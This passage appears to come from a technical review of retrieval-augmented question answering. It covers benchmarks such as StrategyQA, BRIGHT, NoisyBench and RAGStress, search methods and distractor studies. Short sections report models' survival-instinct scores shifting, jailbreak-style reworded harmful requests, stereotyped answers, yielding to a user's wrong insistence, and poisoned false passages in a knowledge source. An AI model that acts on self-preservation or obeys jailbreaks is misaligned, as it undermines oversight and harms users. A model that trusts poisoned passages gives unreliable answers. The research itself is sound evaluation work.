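In another design, *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a language model may propose facts and rules, but a checking program admits only those that a source document supports. The model also can't enter as a fact anything that the rules are supposed to derive. If a contract rule makes a late payment a breach, for example, the model may enter a documented late payment but not the breach itself. This prevents the problem in Feng and Hunter's experiments, where DeepSeek wrote the conclusion into its own premises.

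Li and colleagues tested the parts of the design separately on law, mathematics and medical calculations. Most of the gain in accuracy, up to 35 points, came from letting a program carry out the deduction. The checks mainly made the system withhold doubtful answers. On contract questions, where the system already required two attempts to agree, rechecking the facts against the document removed a quarter of DeepSeek's remaining wrong answers but left more questions unanswered. The checker is itself a language model and can misread a passage in the same way as the model that proposed the fact.

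A strict version of this gate would also reject commonsense facts. The problem about *Walden* never states that Harry is a person, so the program would reject Person(Harry) and the proof would stall again. The program could accept such facts if a reviewed list of commonsense rules, like LLM-TH's intended links, counted as a source, but people would have to write that list and keep it correct.

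## StrategyQA: retrieving premises a question does not name

LLM-TH can connect "drive" with "road trip" because its knowledge base already contains the rule about driving. A document collection contains no such rules, so a system has to search it for the missing premise. Search programs rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, which works when the question names the required fact. An unstated premise may share no words with the question and may concern a different subject.

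Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, built StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, around this difficulty. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" makes clear what to look up. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has the same answer for the same reason, but the reader has to think of comparing the dates. As a rule of thumb, Geva and colleagues call a question implicit if one cannot write out the steps to its answer without new content words.

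Another StrategyQA question is "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" The dataset divides it into four steps, and the table adds a fact that answers each one.

| Step | Fact needed | Words shared with the question |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of battery does a Prius use? | Most older models use a nickel-metal hydride battery | Prius, battery |
| What is that battery made of? | Largely nickel | battery |
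| What is the melting point of that material? | Nickel melts at 1,455 °C | melt |
| Can a microwave get that hot? | A kitchen microwave heats food to about 100 °C | microwave |

The answer is no, at least for a microwave in ordinary use. The question doesn't mention nickel, and nobody would search for its melting point before learning that the battery contains it.

### How a search program ranks passages

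Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual formula, BM25, is:

score = sum over shared words *w* of rarity(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

*f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* limit how much repetition and length matter. Rarity is roughly ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. If a passage has average length and contains each word once, the fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the rarities.

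Suppose a collection has a million passages. "Prius" appears in 100 of them, "microwave" in 1,000, "Toyota" in 2,000, "melt" in 5,000 and "battery" in 10,000. Their rarities are then 9.2, 6.9, 6.2, 5.3 and 4.6, and four invented passages would score as follows.

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| The Toyota Prius has a battery behind the rear seat. | 20.0 |
| Early Prius models used a nickel-metal hydride battery. | 13.8 |
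| A microwave can melt some plastic containers. | 12.2 |
| Nickel melts at 1,455 °C. | 5.3 |

The passage about the rear seat ranks first, although it doesn't help. The passage about nickel scores 5.3 if the program treats "melt" and "melts" as the same word, and 0 otherwise. Even at 5.3, it ranks below roughly 3,000 others, because any passage that mentions "Prius", "microwave" or "Toyota" scores higher.

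Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A neural network turns the question and each passage into vectors, *q* and *p*, and the program ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way. This method can match "melt" with "liquefy", which keyword search can't. But the question is about appliances and car batteries, while the needed passage is about a metal's physical properties, so passages about battery fires or metal in microwaves would probably rank above it.

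### How Geva and colleagues built the questions

When people write questions about a paragraph, they tend to reuse its wording, which makes the paragraph easy to find. Geva and colleagues therefore gave each crowdworker only a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", a short description of it, and the answer the question should have. The worker wrote a question and listed the facts needed to answer it. A second worker wrote the steps for answering it, and three others searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step.

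Language models of the time screened the questions as writers submitted them. The system rejected a question if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models in a second group did. The researchers kept retraining the second group on the questions collected so far, so that writers could not rely on one pattern. The screening rejected 3,305 questions, more than the 2,780 in the finished dataset. The average question has about three steps and slightly more than two evidence paragraphs.

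Two of the researchers checked 100 questions and found that 81% were both implicit and multi-step. When two workers divided the same 50 questions into steps, they followed the same line of reasoning for 44 of them. This agreement is less impressive because, under the dataset's procedure, workers saw the question writer's list of facts.

### What retrieval added in 2021

Geva and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on related tests and on the rest of StrategyQA, then tested it on 490 questions. They searched Wikipedia with BM25. The last column shows how many of the paragraphs people chose were among the top ten results.

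| What RoBERTa received | Accuracy | Chosen paragraphs found |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 63.6% | – |
| Passages found by searching for the question | 63.6% | 17% |
| Passages found by searching for steps that a model wrote | 61.7% | 20% |
| Passages found by searching for steps that people wrote | 62.0% | 28% |
| The paragraphs that people chose | 70.7% | – |
| Those paragraphs, with the steps answered in order | 72.0% | – |

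Always answering "no" would score 53.9%. The researchers answered 87 of 100 sampled questions correctly with access to Wikipedia. They averaged 1.25 searches per question, so they supplied many of the premises from memory.

None of the three search methods helped, and the differences between them are within the variation between training runs. RoBERTa's input was limited to 512 tokens, or about 400 words, so it may have left out some of the retrieved passages. RoBERTa's starting score is low partly by design, because versions of the model were used to filter out questions they could answer.

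The paragraphs chosen by people raised accuracy by 7.1 points, so the rescue rate was at least 19%. Even with these paragraphs, RoBERTa got 29% of the questions wrong, so better search could have solved only part of the problem.

Using the human-written steps as search queries found more of the right paragraphs, but still fewer than three in ten. Most of the failures the researchers examined came from keyword matching, which can miss a passage that uses a synonym, for example. In others, the query lacked its most important word because a step such as "What is the melting point of #2?" refers to an earlier answer by number. A system can replace "#2" with "nickel" if it answers each step before searching for the next, but not if it searches for all the steps at once.

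### BRIGHT

*BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, is a harder test of search alone. It has 1,385 questions from Stack Exchange forums, the programming site LeetCode and mathematics competitions. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how, for the forum questions, annotators followed the links in good answers and used passages from the linked pages as the right results. They also used Google to find distractors, which were pages on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For a mathematics problem, a right result may be another problem that uses the same theorem, even if the two share almost no words.

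nDCG@10 measures how high the relevant passages rank among the first ten results. A relevant passage at position *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. If a question has one relevant passage, ranking it first scores 1, ranking it third scores 0.5, and leaving it out of the top ten scores 0. Researchers usually multiply the average across questions by 100.

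SFR-Embedding-Mistral scored 18.3 on BRIGHT, although it led a general leaderboard for embedding models with 59.0. BM25 scored 14.5, and the best embedding model in the first results, from July 2024, scored 22.5. General-purpose embedding models have not improved much since. In *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 14.0, slightly below BM25. Models trained for this kind of search do better. Three of them score 24.4 to 28.9 in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026).

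Systems that also use a language model have made most of the progress. The highest score on Su and colleagues' leaderboard in June 2025 was 40.3. By December, INF-X-Retriever, from the AI developer INF, had reached 63.4, and it still ranked first on 13 March 2026. In July, *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reported 53.4 for the best of the search agents it compared.

### Letting a model write the query

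A language model that knows what a Prius battery contains can add "nickel" to the query. On BRIGHT, Su and colleagues had models write out their reasoning about each question and used it as the query. The table compares scores for the original questions with scores for the queries written by GPT-4 and by GritLM-7B, a much weaker model.

| Search method | Original question | Query by GPT-4 | Query by GritLM-7B |
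|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 19.4 |
| instructor-xl | 18.9 | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 17.9 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 18.3 | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| GritLM-7B as the search model | 21.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| gte-Qwen1.5-7B | 22.5 | 24.8 | 19.9 |

GPT-4's queries helped every method and moved BM25 from the bottom of this table to the top. BM25 is a keyword search method, and it gained most because it depends entirely on the query containing the right words. GritLM's queries lowered the scores of the three strongest embedding models in the table apart from instructor-xl, so a poor generated query can give worse results than no generated query.

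A related method has the model write a hypothetical answer and searches for passages that resemble it. Some errors in that answer do no harm. If the model writes that a Prius battery contains nickel and that nickel melts at 900 °C, the search can still find a passage about nickel with the correct temperature. But if the model writes that the battery contains lead, the search returns passages about lead, which melts at 327 °C. Even if those passages are accurate, the system will compare the microwave with the melting point of the wrong metal.

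INF cites this risk as a reason not to use hypothetical answers, since people mostly turn to search when the model lacks the knowledge. INF-X-Retriever instead uses a language model to extract what the user wants from a long question. On BRIGHT's long documents, this raised the score from 30.5 to 54.6. The gain doesn't carry over to every kind of search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) ran INF-X-Retriever on ViDoRe v3, a test of searching business documents. They gave it the same embedding model as their own system, and it scored 62.3, while the embedding model alone scored 64.4.

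Some questions also lose information when a model rewrites them. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) includes a task of finding texts similar in style to a given passage. Rewriting the passage with GPT-5.2 hurt the results substantially, probably because keywords capture the topic but not the style.

The language model can also reason first and search afterwards. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) applies this to StrategyQA. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and the program retrieves paragraphs for each sentence and gives more weight to the chains that the paragraphs support. This can catch false statements, but not true ones that are irrelevant to the question.

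### Searching again after reading

At NVIDIA, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues built a search agent, a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again. It starts with the results for the original question, which show it what kind of documents the collection contains. It can then call a search tool as often as it needs before it returns a ranked list.

On BRIGHT, the agent scored 50.8 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.3 with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 38.3 for its embedding model alone. With gpt-oss-120b, it also raised a weaker embedding model's score from 19.6 to 33.9. On ViDoRe v3, the agent took an average of 107 seconds per question instead of 0.67, and it read about 764,000 tokens. The extra time and reading are hard to justify for questions that a single search can answer.

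Better rankings don't guarantee better answers. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured answers directly, using chemistry questions that need up to four linked facts. After removing questions that models could answer from memory, they tested eleven models, either giving them all the paragraphs from which each question had been written or having them search step by step. The models did better with step-by-step search, by up to 25.6 points.

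Astaraki and colleagues suggest that reading all the evidence at once overloads a model. That seems unlikely to be the main reason for the gain, because the paragraphs for a four-step question total only about 750 tokens, roughly a page. The searching model also had several turns to work on the question, and models not trained in long reasoning gained most. Giving a model the right paragraphs one at a time, over the same number of turns, would show how much of the gain came from the search.

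*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. In its experiments, one search raised accuracy sharply. Further rounds changed accuracy little and made the models worse at declining when they should.

### When the first step is wrong

Geva and colleagues trained a model to write the steps for answering a question and found that its steps were often well formed but unsuitable. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", it proposed looking up the depth of the sea and how deep a lifeboat can dive, then comparing the two, even though lifeboats don't dive. Searching for those steps would fill the input with facts about depth, and no later step would correct the plan.

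Astaraki and colleagues observed a similar failure in search agents, where a chain of searches fixed on an irrelevant fact and continued from there. *Subtraction Gets You More* (2026) found that, on questions that need both text and images, IRCoT, which repeatedly writes a sentence of reasoning and searches for it, retrieved fewer of the right items than searching for the question alone. The paper attributes this to inaccurate reasoning sentences that misdirected the search.

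A model can also keep a wrong answer after it receives a passage containing the right one. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, asked four open models difficult questions without documents and kept the ones each model got wrong. They then gave the model passages containing the right answer, sometimes after inserting its earlier wrong answer into the conversation. Accuracy in this experiment is therefore a rescue rate, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected. Inserting the wrong answer as a confident statement, "The answer is ...", lowered this rate by 16.1 points for Nemotron, a small NVIDIA model, even though the passages were the same. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, the rate fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. The experiment can't show how often models abandon right answers, because it included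 only questions they had first got wrong.

In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, two of the models ran their own searches. Placing the page with the answer at the top of the first results often didn't help, because the model never opened it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the input raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. Even then, Nemotron used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 attempts.

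### Whether newer models still gain

Many tests no longer measure whether search helps, because models have learned the answers. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without documents correctly answered 67% of questions drawn largely from Wikipedia, but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus, the harder set that Pagadala and colleagues used. StrategyQA has been public since 2021 and draws on Wikipedia, so a high score on it today is weak evidence about search.

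Search produces large gains on recent facts. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia articles that were new in 2024 and 2025. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, from 39.4% to 83.5% on one-step questions and from 29% to 71% on two-step questions. These figures imply that, of the questions GPT-5 missed without search, search corrected at least 73% of those with one step and at least 59% of those with two. The two-step figures come from only about 60 questions.

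Do and colleagues don't report a damage rate, but the way GPT-5 failed suggests the rate was low. When the search missed at least one needed document, GPT-5 answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, declined 26.5% and got 18.1% wrong. With all the documents, it got 15.5% wrong, so missing evidence mostly led it to decline. However, these questions describe the fact they ask for, so the results show that a recent model can use a fact it has found, but not that it can work out which unstated fact to look for.

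More searching also doesn't help if no document states the fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) separates steps where the search missed the right passage from steps where it found the passage but the passage lacked the needed fact. Searching again improved accuracy in the first group by 8.6% with one method and 25.3% with another. It made no difference in the second group, which made up 27.3% of all steps. Commonsense premises are especially likely to be missing from documents because writers leave them out. For example, an encyclopedia article on lifeboats is unlikely to mention that they can't dive.

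## NoisyBench: irrelevant passages and reasoning models

A search program returns its best matches even when no document states the needed fact. Asked whether a lifeboat can rescue people in a particular sea, it will return true passages about lifeboats and seas that don't settle the question. These passages, called distractors, can change a language model's answer, though a solver would ignore them.

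Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a test called NoisyBench to measure the damage. It has 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests, in four groups:

- **Answering from documents:** three sets of questions, two of which need facts from several documents.
- **Reasoning:** competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a set of difficult logic problems.
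- **Alignment:** multiple-choice questions on self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias.
- **Tool use:** simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

The researchers put each question to a model without a distractor and then with each of three kinds of distractor. Random documents were 100 unrelated texts, and random chat was 20 conversations between other people and a chatbot. Hard negatives were texts on the question's subject that don't help answer it. Some came with the original tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Gemini also checked that they neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, about 9,000 words, and came before the question.

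### What the models lost

All seven models write out their reasoning and date from 2025, so stronger ones have since replaced them. On most of the tests, the score is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. A model that becomes less reliable but still succeeds occasionally loses little on this measure, so the scores can understate how much a single attempt suffers.

Lee and colleagues average the eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest score. Their headline loss of 80.6% is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, the same model's loss is 45%. The table gives ordinary averages calculated from the published scores.

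| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

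Every model scored lower with every kind of distractor, and hard negatives lowered scores the most. They reduced gpt-oss-120b's score by at least 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by at least 29%, relative to what each model scored without them.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME. DeepSeek-R1 fell more on AIME, from 76.0 to 41.4, than on MuSiQue, from 80.0 to 67.2.

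With hard negatives, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every test the researchers examined. They generated five answers to each question and compared them by length, so the result isn't explained by hard questions needing more thought. One question asked for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model correctly identified Texas, read through passages about Tennessee, Nevada and the Great Lakes, considered the right answer, Fort Davis, and then leaned towards Austin.

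The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. The distractor's length had no such effect, so the models were probably using the extra reasoning to judge whether the text was relevant. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Amiraz and colleagues that measured how strongly irrelevant passages distract models and found the effect consistent across models.

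Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools, including a search program and a calculator. The tools raised scores when there were no distractors but lowered them when distractors were present. The researchers suggest that a model with tools relies on whatever text it receives and carries an early mistake into later steps.

### Bias and survival instinct

Lee and colleagues describe some of the results as "emergent misalignment", a term for harmful tendencies that appear without anyone intending them. The term is broader than what they measured, which was the score on the three multiple-choice alignment tests. No model took a harmful action in those tests.

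The bias test, BBQ, includes questions that the text doesn't answer. In one, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the question is who did very well in high school. The correct option is "Cannot answer". After reading random documents, a model filled in the missing information with a stereotype. It reasoned that stories usually portray bartenders as weaker students, and it chose the lawyer.

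The paper's results show that hard negatives caused two large falls on BBQ, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes these falls to random text, but the two models still scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents.

Hard negatives for BBQ can also be stories about the people named in the question. One question names two parents, Noor and Miguel, who refused to sign a school form, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The added text included a story in which Noor accepts the view of a man who appears to be her husband, and the model answered "Noor". In its reasoning on the version without stories, the model quoted an instruction saying that each document argues for one of the options. If the prompt did include that instruction, the model had some reason to treat the stories as evidence.

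Random text had clearer effects on the survival-instinct questions. Random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7 to 49.5, and random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84.4 to 53.7. DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 100 with random documents.

Random text sometimes helped on another safety measure, which tested whether models refused harmful requests reworded to get past their refusals. With random documents added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 36% to 50% on one test and from 40% to 48% on another. On the same tests, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from 79% to 74% and from 86% to 78%.

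### RARE, a reward for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three of the open models. Asking the model to locate relevant passages before answering made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually lowered scores. Programs that rewrite or condense the input also helped little, partly because they discarded some information the task needed.

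Reinforcement learning worked better. The model writes several answers, a second model judges them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. A reward for correct answers alone can't distinguish an answer based on the useful passage from one that is right by luck or from memory. The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) therefore has the model mark the text it is relying on, and adds a reward if the judge finds that this text matches the passage known to be helpful.

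The table shows ordinary averages with hard negatives, calculated as before.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers | With RARE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

RARE raised scores by two to three points over rewarding correct answers alone. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the simpler reward. Part of the improvement was general, because training also raised scores without distractors.

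Two inconsistencies weaken the evidence. The untrained Qwen3-30B scores about ten points higher here than in the main NoisyBench results, although the paper describes both as the same model. That gap is much larger than RARE's gain. The paper's most striking figure for Qwen3-4B is a 55.4% improvement with random documents, but the eleven scores beside it give about 25% by the paper's own averaging method.

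### Whether random text can help

*The Power of Noise*, a 2024 paper by Cuconasu and colleagues, reported that adding random documents could raise accuracy by up to about 35%. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated its experiments and then varied the settings.

The original design used questions that people had typed into Google and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long. Each prompt contained the passage with the answer and up to 18 others. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and MPT, compressed to save memory. They were instructed to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained it. Responses were cut off after 15 tokens and counted as correct if they included an accepted answer.

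With these settings, the replication found the same effect. When the right passage came last, just before the question, Llama 2 answered 56.5% correctly with that passage alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages in front of it. MPT's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 26.8% with six random passages. But when the right passage came first, 14 random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 35.5%. Passages on the same subject as the question lowered accuracy in every position, as in NoisyBench.

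Mazuryk and colleagues then tested four newer models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also gave each model its input in the chat format it was trained on, raised the limit to 100 tokens and removed the instructions about five tokens and "NO-RES". The table compares the right passage alone with the same passage preceded by 14 random ones.

| Model | Old settings, alone | Old settings, 14 random | New settings, alone | New settings, 14 random |
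|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Random passages lowered the accuracy of Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 even with the old settings. Llama 3's apparent gain of 53 points came from its very low starting score. With only the right passage in the prompt, 73.6% of its responses were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding random passages made these placeholders rarer. With the new settings, 14 random passages lowered every model's accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

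The results still depended somewhat on the wording of the prompt. With a second revised prompt, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%, while the other four models' accuracy fell. Cuconasu and colleagues had also tested a more realistic case, in which a search program supplies the passages and the right one may be missing. In this case, the replication found that adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.6% to 29.5%. Mazuryk and colleagues did not repeat this test with the new settings, so their explanation of the gain covers only prompts that contain the right passage.

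Random text was much more harmful in NoisyBench, where it lowered the models' scores by 6 to 14 points. The replication's fourteen 100-word passages were far shorter than NoisyBench's distractors, and its questions were simpler because the answer was stated in the passage next to the question.

### When the search misses

NoisyBench includes only models that reason at length, so it can't show whether they are more easily distracted than other models. Do and colleagues compared both kinds on their questions from recent Wikipedia articles. They separated out the questions each model could answer without documents, so damage rates can be calculated. In the table, a search "misses" if at least one needed document is not among the five it returns.

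| Model | Reasons at length | Damage rate, nothing missed | Damage rate, search missed | Wrong answers, search missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 3% | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 3% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 4% | 23% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 12% | 22% | 37% |
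| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 6% | 32% | 18% |

When the search failed to find relevant passages, the reasoning models lost 10% to 18% of the correct answers they had given without search, and the other models lost 22% to 32%. Some of these damage rates are based on few questions, because several models could answer only about a tenth of the test without search. The rates also count correct answers that a model replaced with "I don't know". Llama 3.3 70B has the highest damage rate but gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-R1, because it declined to answer 52% of the questions.

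The two experiments differ in whether a model can decline to answer without being marked wrong. Do and colleagues invited the models to say when they didn't know and counted those responses separately from wrong answers. Most NoisyBench tasks give no credit for declining, so a confused model scores lower whether it declines or answers wrongly. The exception is BBQ, where "Cannot answer" is often the correct option, and there distractors pushed models towards a definite answer. Similarly, when Do and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more retrieved documents, both models declined less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

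In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's existing knowledge protects it from irrelevant passages. They gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks converted to multiple-choice questions and added ten irrelevant passages to the ten retrieved each time. Accuracy hardly changed on short programming problems, which the model answered 88% correctly without retrieval. It fell sharply on checking claims made in conversations and matching descriptions to code changes, where accuracy without retrieval was much lower, at 47% and 21%.

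Knowing how to solve the problems probably helped because the model could ignore the passages. On the programming problems, retrieval didn't help even without the added noise, and basic retrieval lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. On code changes, it raised accuracy from 21% to 76%, so the model had to find the useful passages among the irrelevant ones. But knowing how to solve a problem is not always enough. DeepSeek-R1 could solve most AIME problems unaided, yet it lost nearly 35 points when given distractors on the same topics as the problems. Nguyen and colleagues chose their distractors at random.

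### Why filtering is hard

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that a small filter can't reliably remove irrelevant passages before the model reads them. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" Whether "exhausted" is relevant depends on who is exhausted, whom the question asks about, and whether it asks about a feeling. If Alice were exhausted instead, the word would not help answer the question.

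Transformers, the networks behind current language models and most filters, compare tokens two at a time. To use a third token, an earlier layer must already have stored information about it in the vector of one of the other two. Each vector can hold only so much. The paper gives a proof that a single layer can't judge relevance in a text of *n* tokens if its capacity is too small, roughly when:

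*m* × *p* × *h* < *n* × *b* / log log *n*

Here *m* is the length of each vector, *p* the number of bits per entry, *h* the number of comparisons the layer runs in parallel, and *b* the number of bits needed to judge one token. Since log log *n* hardly grows, the capacity has to increase almost in proportion to the length of the text.

For practical filters, which have many layers, the argument depends on an unproved conjecture. It therefore gives reason to expect difficulty with long texts, but it doesn't rule out a good small filter.

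In practice, filters improve what the model reads. A common filter is a reranker, which reads the question together with each passage and reorders the search results. In Do and colleagues' experiments, one reranker raised the ranking score of an OpenAI search model from 64.5 to 78.9 on one-step questions and from 49.9 to 68.6 on two-step questions, and the answers also improved. But better passages don't necessarily prevent harm. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues added a reranker to keyword search, the rescue rate rose but the damage rate barely changed.

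Liu and colleagues conclude that the language model itself should learn to ignore irrelevant text. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to this, because training has to lower attention to irrelevant tokens without disturbing the balance among relevant ones. To keep each relevant token's share of attention within 5% of its original value, the adjustments to those tokens can differ by at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Their remedy passes each adjustment through a curve that flattens out, so most relevant tokens receive nearly the same boost.

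Liu and colleagues tested the new method on Llama 3.1 8B with the right documents and three misleading ones in the prompt. Average accuracy over five sets of questions was 50.2% without training, 72.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 74.2% with the new method. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the argument against it. In NoisyBench, the same kind of training usually lowered scores. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same sets, so the model could learn what those sets require, whereas Lee and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on others.

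The two groups also disagree about where to put the question. Liu and colleagues found that putting it before the documents raised accuracy in 27 of 30 comparisons across six models, including a gain of 5.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B on the Google questions. A model reads from left to right, so it can judge each passage as it reads only if it has already seen the question. Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question last, because models seemed to lose track of it while reading a long distractor. Liu and colleagues' prompts held only a few passages, so the best position may depend on the length of the text.

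## RAGStress: false passages in the knowledge source

The distractors in NoisyBench were unhelpful, but they did not change the right answer to any question. Real document collections also contain corrupted passages, with outdated figures, copying errors or mistaken claims. A false passage on the right subject can match a question as well as a true one, so a search is just as likely to return it.

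Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much damage such passages do. They put 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to five models. To build the document collection, they turned all 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set into short reference articles. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, with four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity:

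- **Factual corruption** replaces the right answer with one of the wrong options.
- **Contradiction** keeps the right answer but adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- **Numeric typo** changes a figure in the right answer, for instance by dropping a digit, but keeps the answer's letter.
- **Clutter** (the paper calls it "relevance poisoning") adds two or three off-topic sentences and keeps the right answer.

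Each model answered every question under fifteen conditions: without retrieval, with clean articles, with each of the twelve corrupted versions, and with all versions mixed together. In the conditions with retrieval, the search program returned five articles per question.

### Clean articles that contain the answer

With clean articles, every model scored between 98.6% and 100%. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 42.3% alone, reached 98.6%. The scores were this high because the models only had to copy a letter. Each article repeats the exam question, adds "the correct answer is" with the letter and text of the right option, and then lists all four options with an asterisk beside the right one.

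These scores therefore don't measure how much retrieval helps when a question depends on an unstated premise. The evidence paragraphs in StrategyQA helped far less, because the model still had to combine the facts. The clean condition does show that the models read and used the articles, so the corruption must have caused most of any drop from these scores.

The false articles in RAGStress contain false answers, which a model can compare with the answer it would have given. RAGStress doesn't test whether a model can catch a false premise. For example, a system checking whether a microwave can melt a Prius battery might retrieve a passage that gives nickel's melting point as 90 °C. The passage mentions neither microwaves nor cars, but a model that accepts it will conclude that the battery melts. To catch the error, the model has to know roughly the temperature at which nickel melts.

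### Worse than no retrieval

The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over the three levels of severity where they apply.

| Articles | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Clutter | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
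| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Every model scored lower with factually corrupted articles than with no articles. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.4%, so it lost at least 35% of the answers it would have got right without articles. That share was at least 64% for Qwen3-32B but may have been as low as 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

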